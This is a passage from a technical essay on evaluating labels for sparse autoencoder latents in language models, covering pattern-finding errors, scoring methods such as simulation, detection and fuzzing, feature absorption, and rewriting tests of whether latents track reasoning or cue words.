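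SAEs are meant to reduce this sort of mixing, and the BERT study predates their use on language models, but SAE latents may still be vulnerable. The study reports that the same illusion affects linear combinations of neurons, and an SAE computes each activation from such a combination. Some units may be less vulnerable. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* argues that neurons that promote one particular next token are more likely to behave consistently across texts than the general neurons in the BERT study, because they promote that token whatever the context.

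### Finding themes in anything

People readily see patterns that aren't there. A reader who sees a pattern in one in ten sets of randomly chosen contexts will label about ten of 100 meaningless latents.

Broad themes make this error more likely. If 30% of a corpus has something to do with business, the chance that at least six of ten random contexts fit that theme is about 5%. But a reader looks for any theme that fits. If there are twenty themes, each as common as business and independent of the others, the chance that at least one of them covers six contexts is 62%. For a theme that covers only 2% of the corpus, such as tax law, the chance that at least six of ten contexts match is about one in 80 million. So before accepting a label, we should estimate how much of the corpus it would fit, and require far more than six matches if it fits a third of all text.

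A label can also easily be more specific than the evidence allows. A group of interpretability researchers parodied this in a 2024 April Fools' post. They took a latent that was active on strings of DNA, displayed longer and longer stretches of the surrounding sequence, and declared that it responded to the DNA of a Japanese variety of rat. For another latent, they treated the activation values as Morse code and decoded a message. The reader supplied the details that make such labels seem impressive. Each added detail should rule out passages on which the latent is inactive. The rat label, for example, would require evidence that the latent is inactive on DNA from other animals.

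As a safeguard, we mix decoys into the reading. For every few latents, we add a set of randomly chosen contexts, prepared in the same way and with a random token marked as active. The readers don't know which sets are decoys. If they label one decoy in five, we know roughly how often they would label a latent that has no pattern. They can then tighten their standard until they label almost none of the decoys.

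### When a token is too small a unit

Some properties, such as whether an answer is wrong, whether a message is sarcastic or what a document is about, depend on a stretch of text longer than a single token. A token-level SAE may spread such a property over many latents and positions, so someone reading contexts one token at a time may see only words and punctuation.

Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, trained SAEs on whole messages instead. They averaged Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct's activation vectors over all the tokens in each message of chatbot conversations, then trained an SAE with 32,768 latents to reconstruct the averages. Averaging smooths away what changes from token to token and keeps what persists throughout the message. For comparison, they trained a token-level SAE of the same size on the same conversations.

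One message wrongly stated that 95 is the highest number below 100 without the digit 9 (the correct answer is 88). The token-level SAE's top latents, ranked by activation summed over the message, had labels about digit sums and numerical reasoning, but none about the mistake. The turn-averaged SAE had a latent labelled "Incorrect answers to digit-exclusion number puzzles" and another about confidently stating incorrect mathematical facts. Another message was an outline for a blog post about car safety standards. The turn-averaged latents matched its subject, while the token-level ones matched the outline format, some generic business prose and the word "design".

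The researchers picked these examples by browsing held-out messages for illustrative contrasts, so the examples show what can happen but not how often. The two sets of labels also came from different instructions. For turn-averaged latents, the language model writing the labels read whole messages, each with one activation value, while for token-level latents it saw individual tokens marked in the text. Some of the difference between the labels may come from what the model saw.

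In a larger comparison on 2,000 messages, a language model read the labels of the most active latents and had to pick out the matching message from ten candidates. It succeeded 95.0% of the time with the token-level latents, ranked by their highest activation in the message, and 73.9% of the time with the turn-averaged ones. In a second test, a judge chose which set of labels described the message more completely, and preferred the turn-averaged latents to the same token-level ones 79.7% of the time. The token-level latents pick up distinctive words, which are the easiest way to recognise a message but leave out much of what it is about.

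The chunk-level SAEs of Wang and colleagues use the same idea on ordinary documents. Like the turn-averaged SAE, the version that did best on their ten-context rubric reconstructs the average activation of the text it sees. That average still reflects any word or format that recurs throughout the chunk. To discourage the SAE from encoding these, they trained a second version to predict the average activation of the neighbouring chunk in the same document. The model processes the two chunks separately, so the activations of one carry information about the other only through what the two texts share. The subject of one chunk usually helps to predict the other, but a particular phrase rarely does.

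They tested this second version by using it to find a chunk's neighbour among 749 candidates of the same length. The two chunks shared at most a tenth of their words. The neighbour ranked in the top five 77.0% of the time, compared with 64.1% for the best token-level SAE. This is good evidence that the latents capture more than shared vocabulary, but not that they capture only subject matter, since two chunks of the same document also share a style, a genre and often an author.

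Labels for larger units of text need testing against near misses as much as labels for tokens do. Take the label "Incorrect answers to digit-exclusion number puzzles". If chatbots usually get these puzzles wrong, a latent that responds to any answer to such a puzzle, right or wrong, would have the same top contexts. We could test this by changing the incorrect answer in the message, 95, to the correct one, 88, and checking whether the latent stops activating.

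## Testing a label on text it was not written from

A label written from a latent's top contexts implies that the latent will activate on new passages that fit the label and stay inactive on the rest. This is wrong if the label is too broad or too narrow. For example, a 2024 blog post by the research group EleutherAI describes a latent that activates on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word *stop*" would wrongly include "bus stop", and the label "*stop* after *don't*" would miss "won't stop".

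Recall and precision measure these errors. Recall is the share of activating passages that the label correctly predicts. Precision is the share of passages predicted to activate the latent that do. The broad label has high recall and low precision, and the narrow one has the opposite.

The passages used to test a label must be different from those used to write it, which is easy to get wrong. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined delphi, the open-source library released with *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024). The library used the same random seed to pick passages for writing labels and for testing them, so the model that wrote each label had already been given 10 of the 50 passages used to test that label.

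### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

To test thousands of labels, researchers use a language model as the judge. The oldest method, simulation, comes from Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, a study of neurons at OpenAI. The judge reads the label and a passage, and predicts how active the neuron is on each token. The score is the correlation between the predictions p and the actual activations a over all the test tokens:

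r = Σ(a − ā)(p − p̄) ÷ √(Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(p − p̄)²)

Here ā and p̄ are averages. A score of 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Multiplying every prediction by ten doesn't change the score, so the judge only has to get the relative strengths right.

OpenAI applied this method to all 307,200 neurons of a GPT-2 model, and over 1,000 labels scored at least 0.8. Each score came from ten passages, five with the neuron's highest activations and five picked at random. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) shows how this test can miss errors in a label. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000", but its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". If 1% of passages contain "2001", five random passages will include one only about 5% of the time. The rest of the time, the label can get a perfect score even though the neuron doesn't respond to "2001".

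Huang and colleagues then tested 300 of the labels that had scored at least 0.8. A language model wrote sentences containing what each label described, and the researchers collected sentences that activated the labeled neuron. The labels had an average precision of 0.64 and a recall of 0.50.

Detection asks an easier question. The judge reads the label and several whole passages, and answers 1 or 0 for each, depending on whether it should activate the latent. Paulo and colleagues show five passages at a time. Their instructions to the judge include a sample label, "Words related to American football positions, specifically the tight end position", with these passages and answers:

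| Passage | Expected answer |
|---|---|
| A photo caption naming a tight end | 1 |
| The names of months in *The Lord of the Rings* | 0 |
| A report naming a defensive end | 0 |
| Rules about which videos can carry advertising | 0 |
| A line-up naming two tackles and a guard | 1 |

This small example shows how vague a label can be. If the label covers all football positions, the third answer should be 1, and if it covers only tight ends, the fifth should be 0. Either reading matches four of the five answers.

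In the full test, the judge sees 100 passages that activate the latent, ten from each tenth of its activation range, and 100 that do not. The label's score is the balanced accuracy, which averages the share of activating passages the judge accepts and the share of inactive passages it rejects. If the judge accepts 90 activating passages and 10 inactive ones, the label scores (0.9 + 0.9)/2 = 0.9.

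Fuzzing tests the label on individual tokens. The judge sees passages with some tokens marked and answers whether every marked token fits the label. Some passages have marks on tokens where the latent is active, and others have marks on different tokens. The score is again the judge's accuracy. For the football label, "tight end" would be a correct mark and "to the" an incorrect one.

Comparing a label's scores on different tests can show what is wrong with it. Paulo and colleagues describe the label "Verbs that link a subject to additional information", which scored 0.9 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection. The judge recognised the marked verbs, such as "is", but couldn't tell which passages activated the latent because most prose contains such verbs. Another label, for web addresses with query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation. The judge could recognise a marked web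 address but couldn't predict which parts of an address activated the latent.

Detection and fuzzing ignore how strongly a latent is active. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) tested this with 80 synthetic latents, each with a correct label and a reversed one that swapped the latent's strong and moderate activations. Yes-or-no scoring methods like these ranked the correct label higher for at most 22 latents. A label such as "strongest when a writer withdraws a statement, weaker on other uses of *wait*" therefore needs a test that measures activation strength.

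The scores also depend on choices unrelated to the latent. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) repeated the scoring with different text collections, random samples of passages, label-writing models and wordings of the same label. For simulation on the small model Pythia-160M, the random sample accounted for 59% of the variance in scores, and the SAE design for less than 7%. Detection was the most stable method, and fuzzing was unreliable throughout. Even rewording a label without changing its meaning changed which latents had high fuzzing scores. A researcher who wants to keep the best-scoring latents should therefore average each score over several samples of passages.

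### What a score of 0.9 means on ordinary text

The football label's score of 0.9 comes from a test set in which half the passages activate the latent. Suppose the latent is active on only 0.1% of ordinary passages, and the judge makes errors at the same rates as before. In a collection of 100,000 passages, we would see:

| | Latent active | Latent inactive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge predicts activity | 90 | 9,990 | 10,080 |
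| Judge predicts no activity | 10 | 89,910 | 89,920 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

The precision is 90 ÷ 10,080, or about 0.9%, compared with 90% on the balanced test set. The label still carries information, because a passage that fits it is about nine times as likely as average to activate the latent. But if someone searched a corpus for passages that fit the label, more than 99 in 100 of them would leave the latent inactive.

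Accuracy on ordinary text is a poor measure because a label that never predicts activity would be right 99.9% of the time. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) therefore uses the F1 score, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR ÷ (P + R). F1 only helps if the test set has realistic proportions of active and inactive examples. The football label has an F1 of 0.9 on the balanced set but 0.02 on ordinary text.

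Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested whether 18 metrics score a correct label above one that is too narrow and one that is too broad. Their example is a unit that activates on pictures of dogs and cats but not on a bear, a monkey or a flamingo. The correct label is "pet", but the label "animal" has perfect recall and the label "dog" has perfect precision. Only five metrics passed both tests, including F1 and ordinary correlation. AUROC failed, as did correlation computed on a mix of top and random passages.

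It isn't necessary to have the judge read 100,000 passages. We can measure recall on activating passages and the false-positive rate (the share of inactive passages that the judge accepts) on random ones. Running the SAE on a large corpus gives the latent's frequency. Then

precision = frequency × recall ÷ (frequency × recall + (1 − frequency) × false-positive rate)

A small false-positive rate is hard to measure. To show that the football label has a precision of at least 50%, we would need to show that this rate is below about 0.09%. Even with a judge that made no errors, this would take about 3,300 random passages at 95% confidence. If the judge wrongly accepts one random passage in a hundred, even a perfect label will seem to have a precision of about 9%. People should therefore check a sample of the false positives before rejecting the label.

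### Choosing passages that do not activate the latent

Random passages make an easy test because they rarely resemble the passages that activate the latent. If a latent is active on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't", hardly any random passage would contain "stop", so the overly broad label "the word *stop*" would score almost as well as the correct one. Paulo and colleagues also note that random passages cannot show whether a latent responds to a word everywhere or only in a particular context.

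The near misses that help a reader interpret top contexts are also harder negatives. For example, "the bus stop" tests the broad label. Passages that activate a neighbouring latent are harder negatives too. EleutherAI finds neighbours by comparing decoder directions, and Paulo and colleagues note that many labels do not distinguish a latent's passages from those of its neighbours.

Hard negatives don't appear in the test set at their natural frequency, so precision on them doesn't measure precision on ordinary text. It is better to report separate results for random and hard passages.

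A fair test also shouldn't reveal the answers through how it presents the passages. Chen examined fuzzing tests for 500 latents on Neuronpedia, a public website of latents and their labels. In 91.3% of the activating passages, the strongest activation was on the middle token, because the website had cut the passages around it. A rule that ignored the label and answered "yes" whenever the middle token was marked had a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language-model judges. Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the code. When he placed the marks on the inactive passages at random instead, the rule's score fell to 0.880.

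Chen found no sign that the judges had used this shortcut, though only 16 test items per judge could have revealed it. Still, a score of 0.84 on these passages is weak evidence that a label is good. Chen recommends cutting passages at random positions, placing the same number of marks in both groups, reporting the best score possible without the label, and repeating the test with labels shuffled among latents. On passages cut at random positions, one judge had a simulation score of 0.331 with the real labels and 0.013 with shuffled ones, so it was using the labels.

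### Passages that should activate the latent but don't

A language model can write new passages from a label, and running them through the SAE shows which ones the latent misses. EleutherAI did this for 300 labels and found that many produced no activating sentences. In an example from *SAEExplainer* (2026), sentences written from the label "third-person singular verbs" failed to activate the latent, which responded instead to the word "Hates" in film titles.

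If a passage generated from a label doesn't activate the latent, the problem could be the label or the latent. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, avoid this ambiguity by giving a language model 15 short passages that activate a latent, without a label, and asking for ten more like them. The latent's sensitivity is the share of the new passages that activate it.

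One test of sensitivity, the share of passages similar to a latent's activating text that also activate it, used an SAE with about a million latents, trained on Gemma 2 2B. Of the 1,347 latents whose labels had an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 (about 6%) responded to half or fewer of the similar passages, and 23 of those responded to a fifth or fewer.

The failures seem to reflect gaps in the latents rather than bad imitations. People rated 62 of the passages that failed to activate the latent, without knowing where they came from. They judged 79% to be indistinguishable from the activating passages, compared with 83% for passages that did activate the latent.

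Average sensitivity fell from 0.92 to 0.94 in SAEs with 65,000 latents to 0.85 to 0.87 in those with a million. Smaller SAEs of seven designs showed the same trend. Tian and colleagues left rare latents out of these averages, along with those that stopped responding when their passages were shortened. That excluded 79% of the latents in the widest SAEs, and the study doesn't show how sensitive those are.

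High sensitivity doesn't show that a latent follows meaning, either. The researchers illustrate their method with a latent for watermelons, and every generated passage they show contains the word "watermelon". A latent that detected only the word would get a perfect score on these passages.

### Feature absorption

Some of these gaps follow a pattern that SAE training produces. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied it in *A is for Absorption* using spelling, where the correct answer is always known. They asked Gemma 2 2B for the first letter of a word and looked for latents that tracked each letter. In an SAE with about 16,000 latents, latent 6510 seemed to mean "starts with S", and it detected words beginning with S with an F1 of 0.81. But it did not activate on "short". Latent 1085, which tracks variants of "short", activated instead.

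The model could still spell "short", so it had to represent the first letter somewhere. Chanin and colleagues trained a linear probe to find the direction for "starts with S" and compared it with the latents' directions. Latent 1085 had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with this direction, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But latent 1085 was about five times as active on "short" as latent 6510 usually was on words beginning with S, so it added a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

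The researchers then set each latent to zero in turn. Removing latent 1085 reduced the model's preference for the correct letter far more than removing any other latent. The effect disappeared when they first removed the "starts with S" component from latent 1085's direction. Latent 1085, the latent for "short", had absorbed the information about spelling.

A simple calculation shows why training favours this. Let s be the direction for "starts with S" and t the direction for "short", both of length 1 and at right angles. The activation vector for "short" is s + t. The SAE can reconstruct it perfectly in two ways:

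| Solution | Active latents | Total activity |
|---|---|---|
| Separate latents for s and t | 2 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| One latent with direction (s + t)/√2 | 1 | √2 ≈ 1.41 |

The second solution has a lower activity penalty, and in a TopK SAE it uses one of the K active latents instead of two. It requires the "starts with S" latent to stay inactive on "short", so training creates the gap. Experiments with synthetic data confirmed this. An SAE recovered four features perfectly when they occurred independently, but it developed this kind of gap when one feature occurred only alongside another.

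They found absorption in every SAE they tested on language models, including hundreds that other researchers had released. It was more common in wider and sparser SAEs, which fits Tian and colleagues' finding of lower sensitivity in wide SAEs. The method covers only first letters and the first 18 of the model's 26 layers. It also probably undercounts absorption, since it counts a case only when a single latent takes over.

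The label "starts with S" describes latent 6510's activations well, because nearly all of them are on words beginning with S. But because of absorption, the latent does not fire on some S words, such as "short". A correct label would have to list these exceptions, which no one could guess from the top contexts. Someone who used the latent to find every word beginning with S would miss them without knowing it. The same could happen with a latent for deception or harmful requests if a more specialised latent fired in its place in some cases.

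When a passage fits the label but the latent is inactive, we should check which other latents are active on the same tokens. If one of them has a narrower version of the label and its decoder direction is partly aligned with the inactive latent's, absorption is a likely explanation. Otherwise, the label is probably too broad.

### What a high score supports

A high score on new passages, including hard negatives, is good evidence that the label describes when the latent is active. The label may still have nothing to do with meaning, since one about spelling, such as "starts with S", could also score well. A high score also doesn't show that the model learned the pattern, because labels for latents from models with random weights can score similarly. When OpenAI announced the simulation method, it warned that even high-scoring labels might do badly on unfamiliar kinds of text, because they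 only describe a correlation.

Often a label about meaning and a label about form both score well. Suppose a latent is active only on the stock phrases from the ten-context example ("wait", "hold on" and "scratch that"), and that in 90% of its activating passages the writer is correcting an earlier statement. One label is "the writer corrects an earlier statement", and the other lists the three phrases. We test both on 100 activating passages and 100 inactive ones, with a judge that makes no mistakes:

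| Inactive passages | Score for "corrects a statement" | Score for the three phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Random, one of which contains a correction | (0.90 + 0.99)/2 = 0.945 | 1.0 |
| Corrections that use none of the phrases | (0.90 + 0)/2 = 0.45 | 1.0 |

A researcher who tested only the first label on random passages would see a score of 0.945 and probably accept the label. The second set of passages shows that the latent responds to the phrases. A language model asked to imitate the activating passages would probably reuse those phrases, so we would have to deliberately write passages that keep the correction but change the words.

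## Rewriting text to separate wording from meaning

In ordinary text, the word "wait" and corrections of earlier statements usually appear together, so reading more of it rarely shows which of them activates a latent. A researcher has to write passages that contain one without the other, either by adding the cue words to text that lacks the meaning or by replacing the cue words while keeping the meaning.

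### Four versions of one passage

Combining the two kinds of rewriting gives four versions of a passage. Here they are for the cue "wait" and the meaning "the writer corrects an earlier statement":

| | Correction | No correction |
|---|---|---|
| "Wait" present | That gives 14. Wait, I forgot to carry the one. | That gives 14. Wait for the others to finish. |
| "Wait" absent | That gives 14, which is too low because I forgot to carry the one. | That gives 14. Write it under the line. |

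Now suppose we write fifty such sets and average the activations of four latents over each version (the numbers are invented):

| Latent | "Wait" and a correction | "Wait" only | Correction only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic latent | 8 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Cue detector | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Mixture | 8 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| "Wait" used to correct | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Passages labelled "reasoning" and "not reasoning" come mostly from the outer two columns, where the four latents are identical. The middle columns tell them apart. If a, w, c and n are a latent's averages in the four columns, from left to right, then

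effect of meaning = ½[(a − w) + (c − n)]

effect of cue = ½[(a − c) + (w − n)]

The semantic latent scores 7.5 for meaning and 0.5 for the cue, and the cue detector scores 0 and 8. The other two latents both score 4 and 4, although one responds to either meaning or the cue and the other needs both at once, so it is better to report all four averages than a single score. Only the semantic latent would meet the three criteria that Ma and colleagues set for a genuine reasoning feature.

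### Inserting cue words into unrelated text

Ma and colleagues fill in the "cue only" column by inserting words into web text. They took 1,000 texts from a collection of worked reasoning and 1,000 from the Pile, cut them all to 64 tokens, and kept the 100 latents with the highest Cohen's d. Then they did the following for each latent:

1. Average the latent's activation over every occurrence of each token in the reasoning texts, and rank the tokens by this average. Do the same for pairs of tokens that occur at least three times and triples that occur at least twice.
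2. Insert some of the top-ranked items into 500 web texts. There are eight methods. Four of them insert three single tokens, at the start, scattered through the text, in place of random words, or as a list with commas. The others insert two pairs, one triple, or tokens together with the words that usually precede them.
3. For each method, compute d between the web texts with and without the insertion, and keep the largest of the eight values.

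The largest value puts the latent in one of four classes:

| Class | Cohen's d | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Token-driven | 0.8 or more | below 0.01 |
| Partially token-driven | 0.5 to 0.8 | below 0.01 |
| Weakly token-driven | 0.2 to 0.5 | below 0.05 |
| Context-dependent | below 0.2, or not significant | |

They repeated this in 22 configurations. Fourteen of these combined seven model layers with two collections of reasoning, one on mathematics problems and one on general questions, and 45% to 90% of the candidates in them fell into one of the three token-driven classes. The share was 43% to 83% in six configurations covering three other models, and 95% and 96% in two that repeated one configuration with different ranking scores.

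These percentages count a small nudge and a complete takeover alike. It is more informative to compare the effect of the insertion with the effect of real reasoning text, which Ma and colleagues also report:

| Model and reasoning texts | Average d, reasoning against web text | Average d, best insertion | Token-driven | Any token-driven class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B, layer 27, mathematics | 0.89 | 1.47 | 66% | 89% |
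| Gemma-3-12B, layer 22, mathematics | 0.84 | 0.54 | 23% | 45% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 16, general | 1.02 | 0.61 | 26% | 67% |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 13, general | 0.60 | 0.21 | 1% | 43% |

In Gemma-3-4B, inserting a few tokens shifted the latents more than reasoning did, so these latents seem unlikely to track reasoning. In Gemma-2-2B, the best insertion produced about a third of the shift that reasoning did, so most of the latents in that model's 43% respond slightly to the words that activate them most and much more to something else in the reasoning texts.

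Averages can also hide this difference. In Gemma-3-12B at layer 22, the mean activation was 417 on web text, 550 after insertion and 558 on reasoning, which Ma and colleagues describe as parity. But the medians were 26, 69 and 144. The insertion closed 94% of the gap between the means but only 36% of the gap between the medians, probably because a few latents with very large activations dominate the mean.

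### Whether the insertion test is too easy to fail

Taking the best of eight methods gives a latent eight chances to be classed as token-driven. Luck explains little of the result, because the standard error of d is only about 0.06 with 500 texts in each group. A latent that the insertions don't affect has less than a 1% chance of reaching 0.2 with even one of the eight methods. Small real effects are a bigger problem. If every method truly raises d by 0.1, which is below the threshold, at least one of eight independent measurements will exceed 0.2 about 37% of the time. The rule therefore inflates the "weakly token-driven" class but hardly affects the "token-driven" one. Choosing the method on half of the web texts and measuring d on the other half would remove the bias.

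The study also reports no control with random tokens. In the one configuration where Ma and colleagues compare the methods, placing tokens at the start of the text had the largest effect for 70% of the latents. The first tokens of a text can have unusual activation vectors, as the work on massive activations showed, so three arbitrary words in that position might also raise the activation of some latents. But a token at the start has no reasoning before it, so if a latent is as active there as in the middle of a proof, its activation can't depend on the earlier steps.

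This test doesn't suit some labels. It would almost certainly classify Anthropic's Golden Gate Bridge latent as token-driven, because inserting the bridge's name into a web page would activate it. But the latent also responds to the bridge in other languages and in pictures. Naming the bridge also brings in its meaning, so no text can contain the cue alone. The test is informative for reasoning because people often write "wait" and "let us consider" without reasoning.

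### Counterexamples written by a language model

Across the fourteen main configurations, 364 latents were context-dependent, meaning that insertion had no clear effect on them. Ma and colleagues tested up to 20 from each configuration, 248 in all, using the language model Gemini 3 Pro to look for counterexamples. They gave Gemini each latent's top tokens, some reasoning texts that activated it strongly, and its activation on each token of those texts. Gemini used these to propose a pattern that the latent might detect. In each round, it then wrote five non-reasoning passages that fit the pattern and five paraphrases of the strongly activating texts that kept the reasoning but changed the vocabulary, grammar or presentation.

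The researchers ran every passage through the original model and compared the latent's activation with its maximum on the reasoning texts. A non-reasoning passage counted as a false positive if it activated the latent above half that maximum, and a paraphrase counted as a false negative if the activation stayed below one twentieth of it. The search stopped after finding three of each, or after ten rounds. Gemini then read all the evidence and decided whether the latent was a genuine reasoning feature.

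It accepted none of the 248 latents and rejected 236 with high confidence. It also rejected all 117 that went through the same procedure in the three other models.

One of the rejected latents in Gemma-3-4B is active on the word "I" in the phrase "First, I need to". Its activation was about 677 both on text that plans a calculation and on a passage about wiping a table. It was nearly inactive on a paraphrase that begins "Start by noting the 7 marbles Olivia has originally" and adds two more to get nine. The paraphrase still solves the problem step by step, so this is convincing evidence that the latent responds to the wording rather than the reasoning.

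Other counterexamples are weaker. For a latent that seems to respond to first-person planning, one supposedly non-reasoning passage describes someone working out which board of a bookshelf goes at the bottom by looking for the pre-drilled holes. Many readers would call that reasoning. For another latent, the original text plans how to answer a question about AI, while one paraphrase only states that surrounding information helps AI systems interpret ambiguous queries. The paraphrase removed the planning along with the wording, so the latent's inactivity may be correct.

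Ma and colleagues don't report that people checked the rewrites. Tian and colleagues show a way to do this in their study of how reliably latents activate on similar text. They mixed the generated passages with 24 that did activate the latent and 16 written for unrelated latents, and didn't tell the raters which were which. The raters judged 96% of the genuine passages indistinguishable from the latent's other activating texts or closely related to them, and all the unrelated ones weakly related or unrelated, so they could tell a good match from a bad one. To check rewrites of reasoning text, raters would also have to judge whether each paraphrase still contains the reasoning and whether each non-reasoning passage lacks it.

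### Searching until something fails

A search with a stopping rule will eventually find failures in almost any latent. Gemini could write 50 paraphrases over ten rounds. If a good latent stays active on 90% of faithful paraphrases, there is an 89% chance that at least three of the 50 will silence it. If it stays active on 95%, the chance is still 46%.

However, the searches finished too quickly for this to explain most of the failures. Ma and colleagues give the number of rounds for 153 latents, and for three quarters of them the search found three false positives and three false negatives within two rounds. If only one paraphrase in ten failed to activate a latent, about 7% of latents would produce three false negatives in two rounds, so the real failure rates must have been much higher.

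Whether a search is fair also depends on the claim. If the claim is that a latent tracks reasoning however it is worded, it is fair to search for the worst wording. The weaker claim that it usually tracks reasoning requires a failure rate instead, measured on a set of paraphrases fixed in advance by someone who hasn't seen the latent's top tokens. If none of 30 independent paraphrases stops the latent from firing, its failure rate is probably below 10%.

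### The missing positive control

The study doesn't test the procedure on a latent already known to follow meaning, as a positive control, so we don't know how often it would wrongly reject such a latent.

The size of this gap can be worked out. With no passes among 248 latents, the true pass rate is probably below 1.2% (three divided by 248), if we treat them as a random sample. Let s be the chance that a truly semantic latent would pass. The share of semantic latents among the candidates is then at most 1.2% divided by s:

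| Chance that a semantic latent passes | Largest share of semantic latents consistent with the result |
|---|---|
| 90% | about 1.3% |
| 50% | about 2.4% |
| 10% | about 12% |
| 0% | no limit |

The result is strong if the procedure is reasonably accurate, but would mean nothing if the procedure rejected every latent. The marble example suggests that it often rejects latents for good reasons, but a handful of good rejections are not enough to show that it is accurate.

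Positive controls for reasoning are hard to find because nobody has established that any latent follows reasoning. A researcher could use latents for other subjects that respond to the same content in several languages, and adapt the instructions to those subjects. They could also train a linear probe on reasoning texts and paraphrases that share few words, then test its output as if it were a latent. If the probe passes, the test can recognise a direction that follows reasoning. If it fails, either the procedure is too strict or that layer has no such direction, and the latents' failures are little evidence about SAEs in particular.

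The researchers also used Gemini to propose each pattern, write the passages and give the verdict. A separate judge who sees only the passages and activations would be less likely to favour the proposed pattern.

### Why a sparsity penalty favours cues

In the theorem behind these experiments, the activation vector on reasoning text is a·v + b·g, a fixed cue plus variation spread over m other directions. Ma and colleagues assume that all the directions are at right angles and that the SAE has exactly one latent for each, so the loss splits into a separate problem for every direction. If the vector has coordinate x along a direction, the best activation z minimises

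(x − z)² + λ|z|

For a positive z, the derivative is 2(z − x) + λ, which is zero at z = x − λ/2. If x is smaller than λ/2, that point is negative and the best choice is z = 0.

The cue has a single coordinate of size a, while the m coordinates of the variation have a typical size of b/√m. The table extends the earlier example, with a = b = 1 and λ = 0.2, to other values of m and shows how much energy (the sum of squared coordinates) survives on average:

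| Component | Typical size of a coordinate | Energy kept |
|---|---|---|
| Cue, 1 direction | 1 | 81% |
| Variation over 9 directions | 0.33 | 60% |
| Variation over 100 directions | 0.10 | 15% |
| Variation over 900 directions | 0.03 | 0.04% |

The total energy before the penalty is the same in every row. What matters is how thinly it is spread.

For a TopK SAE, the theorem limits the share of the variation's energy that survives to

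(K/m) × (2 ln(2m) + 2)

With 900 directions and K = 10, this is at most 19%. At K = 53 or more, the formula gives a value above 1, which sets no limit. The conclusion therefore holds only when the meaning spreads over far more directions than the SAE can use at once.

The theorem also assumes that directions are at right angles, which leaves out superposition, the overlap that motivates SAEs. It analyses how a finished SAE would encode one vector, not which directions training would find, and it allows negative activations, which SAE latents can't have. The most important assumption is still that reasoning texts share only the cue, since a shared reasoning direction with strength 0.5 would still be encoded, with strength 0.4.

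### No single latent, or no information

In the theorem's idealised setting, the SAE discards most of the variation in reasoning, so even all its latents together would carry little of it. But the experiments test latents one at a time, and Ma and colleagues say their results don't rule out reasoning information that is spread over many latents or mixed with cues in a single latent.

Suppose one latent responds to stated assumptions, another to comparisons of two cases, and a third to conclusions. Each also activates on text that is clearly not reasoning, so each fails the criteria. But a passage that activates all three in order is likely to be an argument, and a classifier that uses all three latents could recognise it.

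A direct test would be to train a classifier on all the latents and a linear probe on the raw activation vectors, and compare the two on paraphrased reasoning and on cue-filled text without reasoning. If the probe succeeds and the classifier fails, the SAE has lost the information. If both succeed but no single latent does, the information is spread over several latents. If both fail, the model may not represent reasoning linearly at that layer.

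The choice of candidates also limits the conclusion. The 100 latents with the largest group difference make up 0.6% of a 16,384-latent SAE, and this ranking tends to leave out latents for a single kind of argument. Cutting each text to 64 tokens probably also favoured latents that respond to statements of intent, because worked solutions tend to open with what the writer is about to do, while corrections and changes of plan usually come later. Many of the latents described in detail respond to some version of "First, I need to".

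Comparing datasets also suggests that the candidates follow style. A latent for reasoning in general should be among the top latents for both mathematics texts and general questions. Ma and colleagues compared the top 100 latents for each in six layers of the Gemma 3 models, and only 11 to 32 latents per layer appeared on both lists.

### The steering result and two that point the other way

As a supplementary check, Ma and colleagues steered Gemma-3-12B with its top three latents, adding each decoder direction at twice the latent's highest activation on reasoning text. They measured accuracy on 30 competition mathematics problems and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Without steering, the model answered 26.7% of the mathematics problems and 37.9% of the GPQA questions correctly. The table shows how far accuracy fell with each latent, in percentage points:

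| Latent | Fall on mathematics | Fall on GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| 1053 | 6.7 | 24.3 |
| 0 | 16.7 | 17.7 |
| 578 | none | 4.6 |

The abstract describes these changes as minimal, but that is true only of the last row. With latent 1053, accuracy on GPQA was 13.6%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so steering this strongly probably damaged the model's output in general. The study included no weaker setting, and the result is poor evidence about reasoning either way.

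Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, amplified latents that they identify with reasoning. This raised scores on reasoning benchmarks by 2.2% and made reasoning traces 20.5% longer. *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) picks latents that raise the model's scores for keywords of a particular reasoning strategy, then ranks them by how well they control that strategy. Steering with them redirected models from wrong reasoning paths to right ones and raised accuracy by seven percentage points.

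These gains are compatible with the failures in the rewriting tests. Both groups started from vocabulary associated with reasoning, so they were likely to select latents tied to particular words, and steering with a word detector can also prompt a model to check its work. Word detection could also explain why Galichin and colleagues found their latents only in models trained to reason, since such models write "wait" more often than others. Ma and colleagues used their own method to select latents from the SAE that Galichin's group had trained. Between 59% and 77% of the top candidates responded to inserted tokens, and none of the 40 they examined further passed.

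### When a paraphrase silences a latent for another reason

A latent that stops activating on a paraphrase may not be a cue detector. In a TopK SAE, a latent is active only if its score is among the K highest. Suppose K = 2 and three latents have scores of 5.0, 3.1 and 3.0. A paraphrase that changes the last two scores to 3.05 and 3.1 switches the second latent off, although its score fell by only 0.05.

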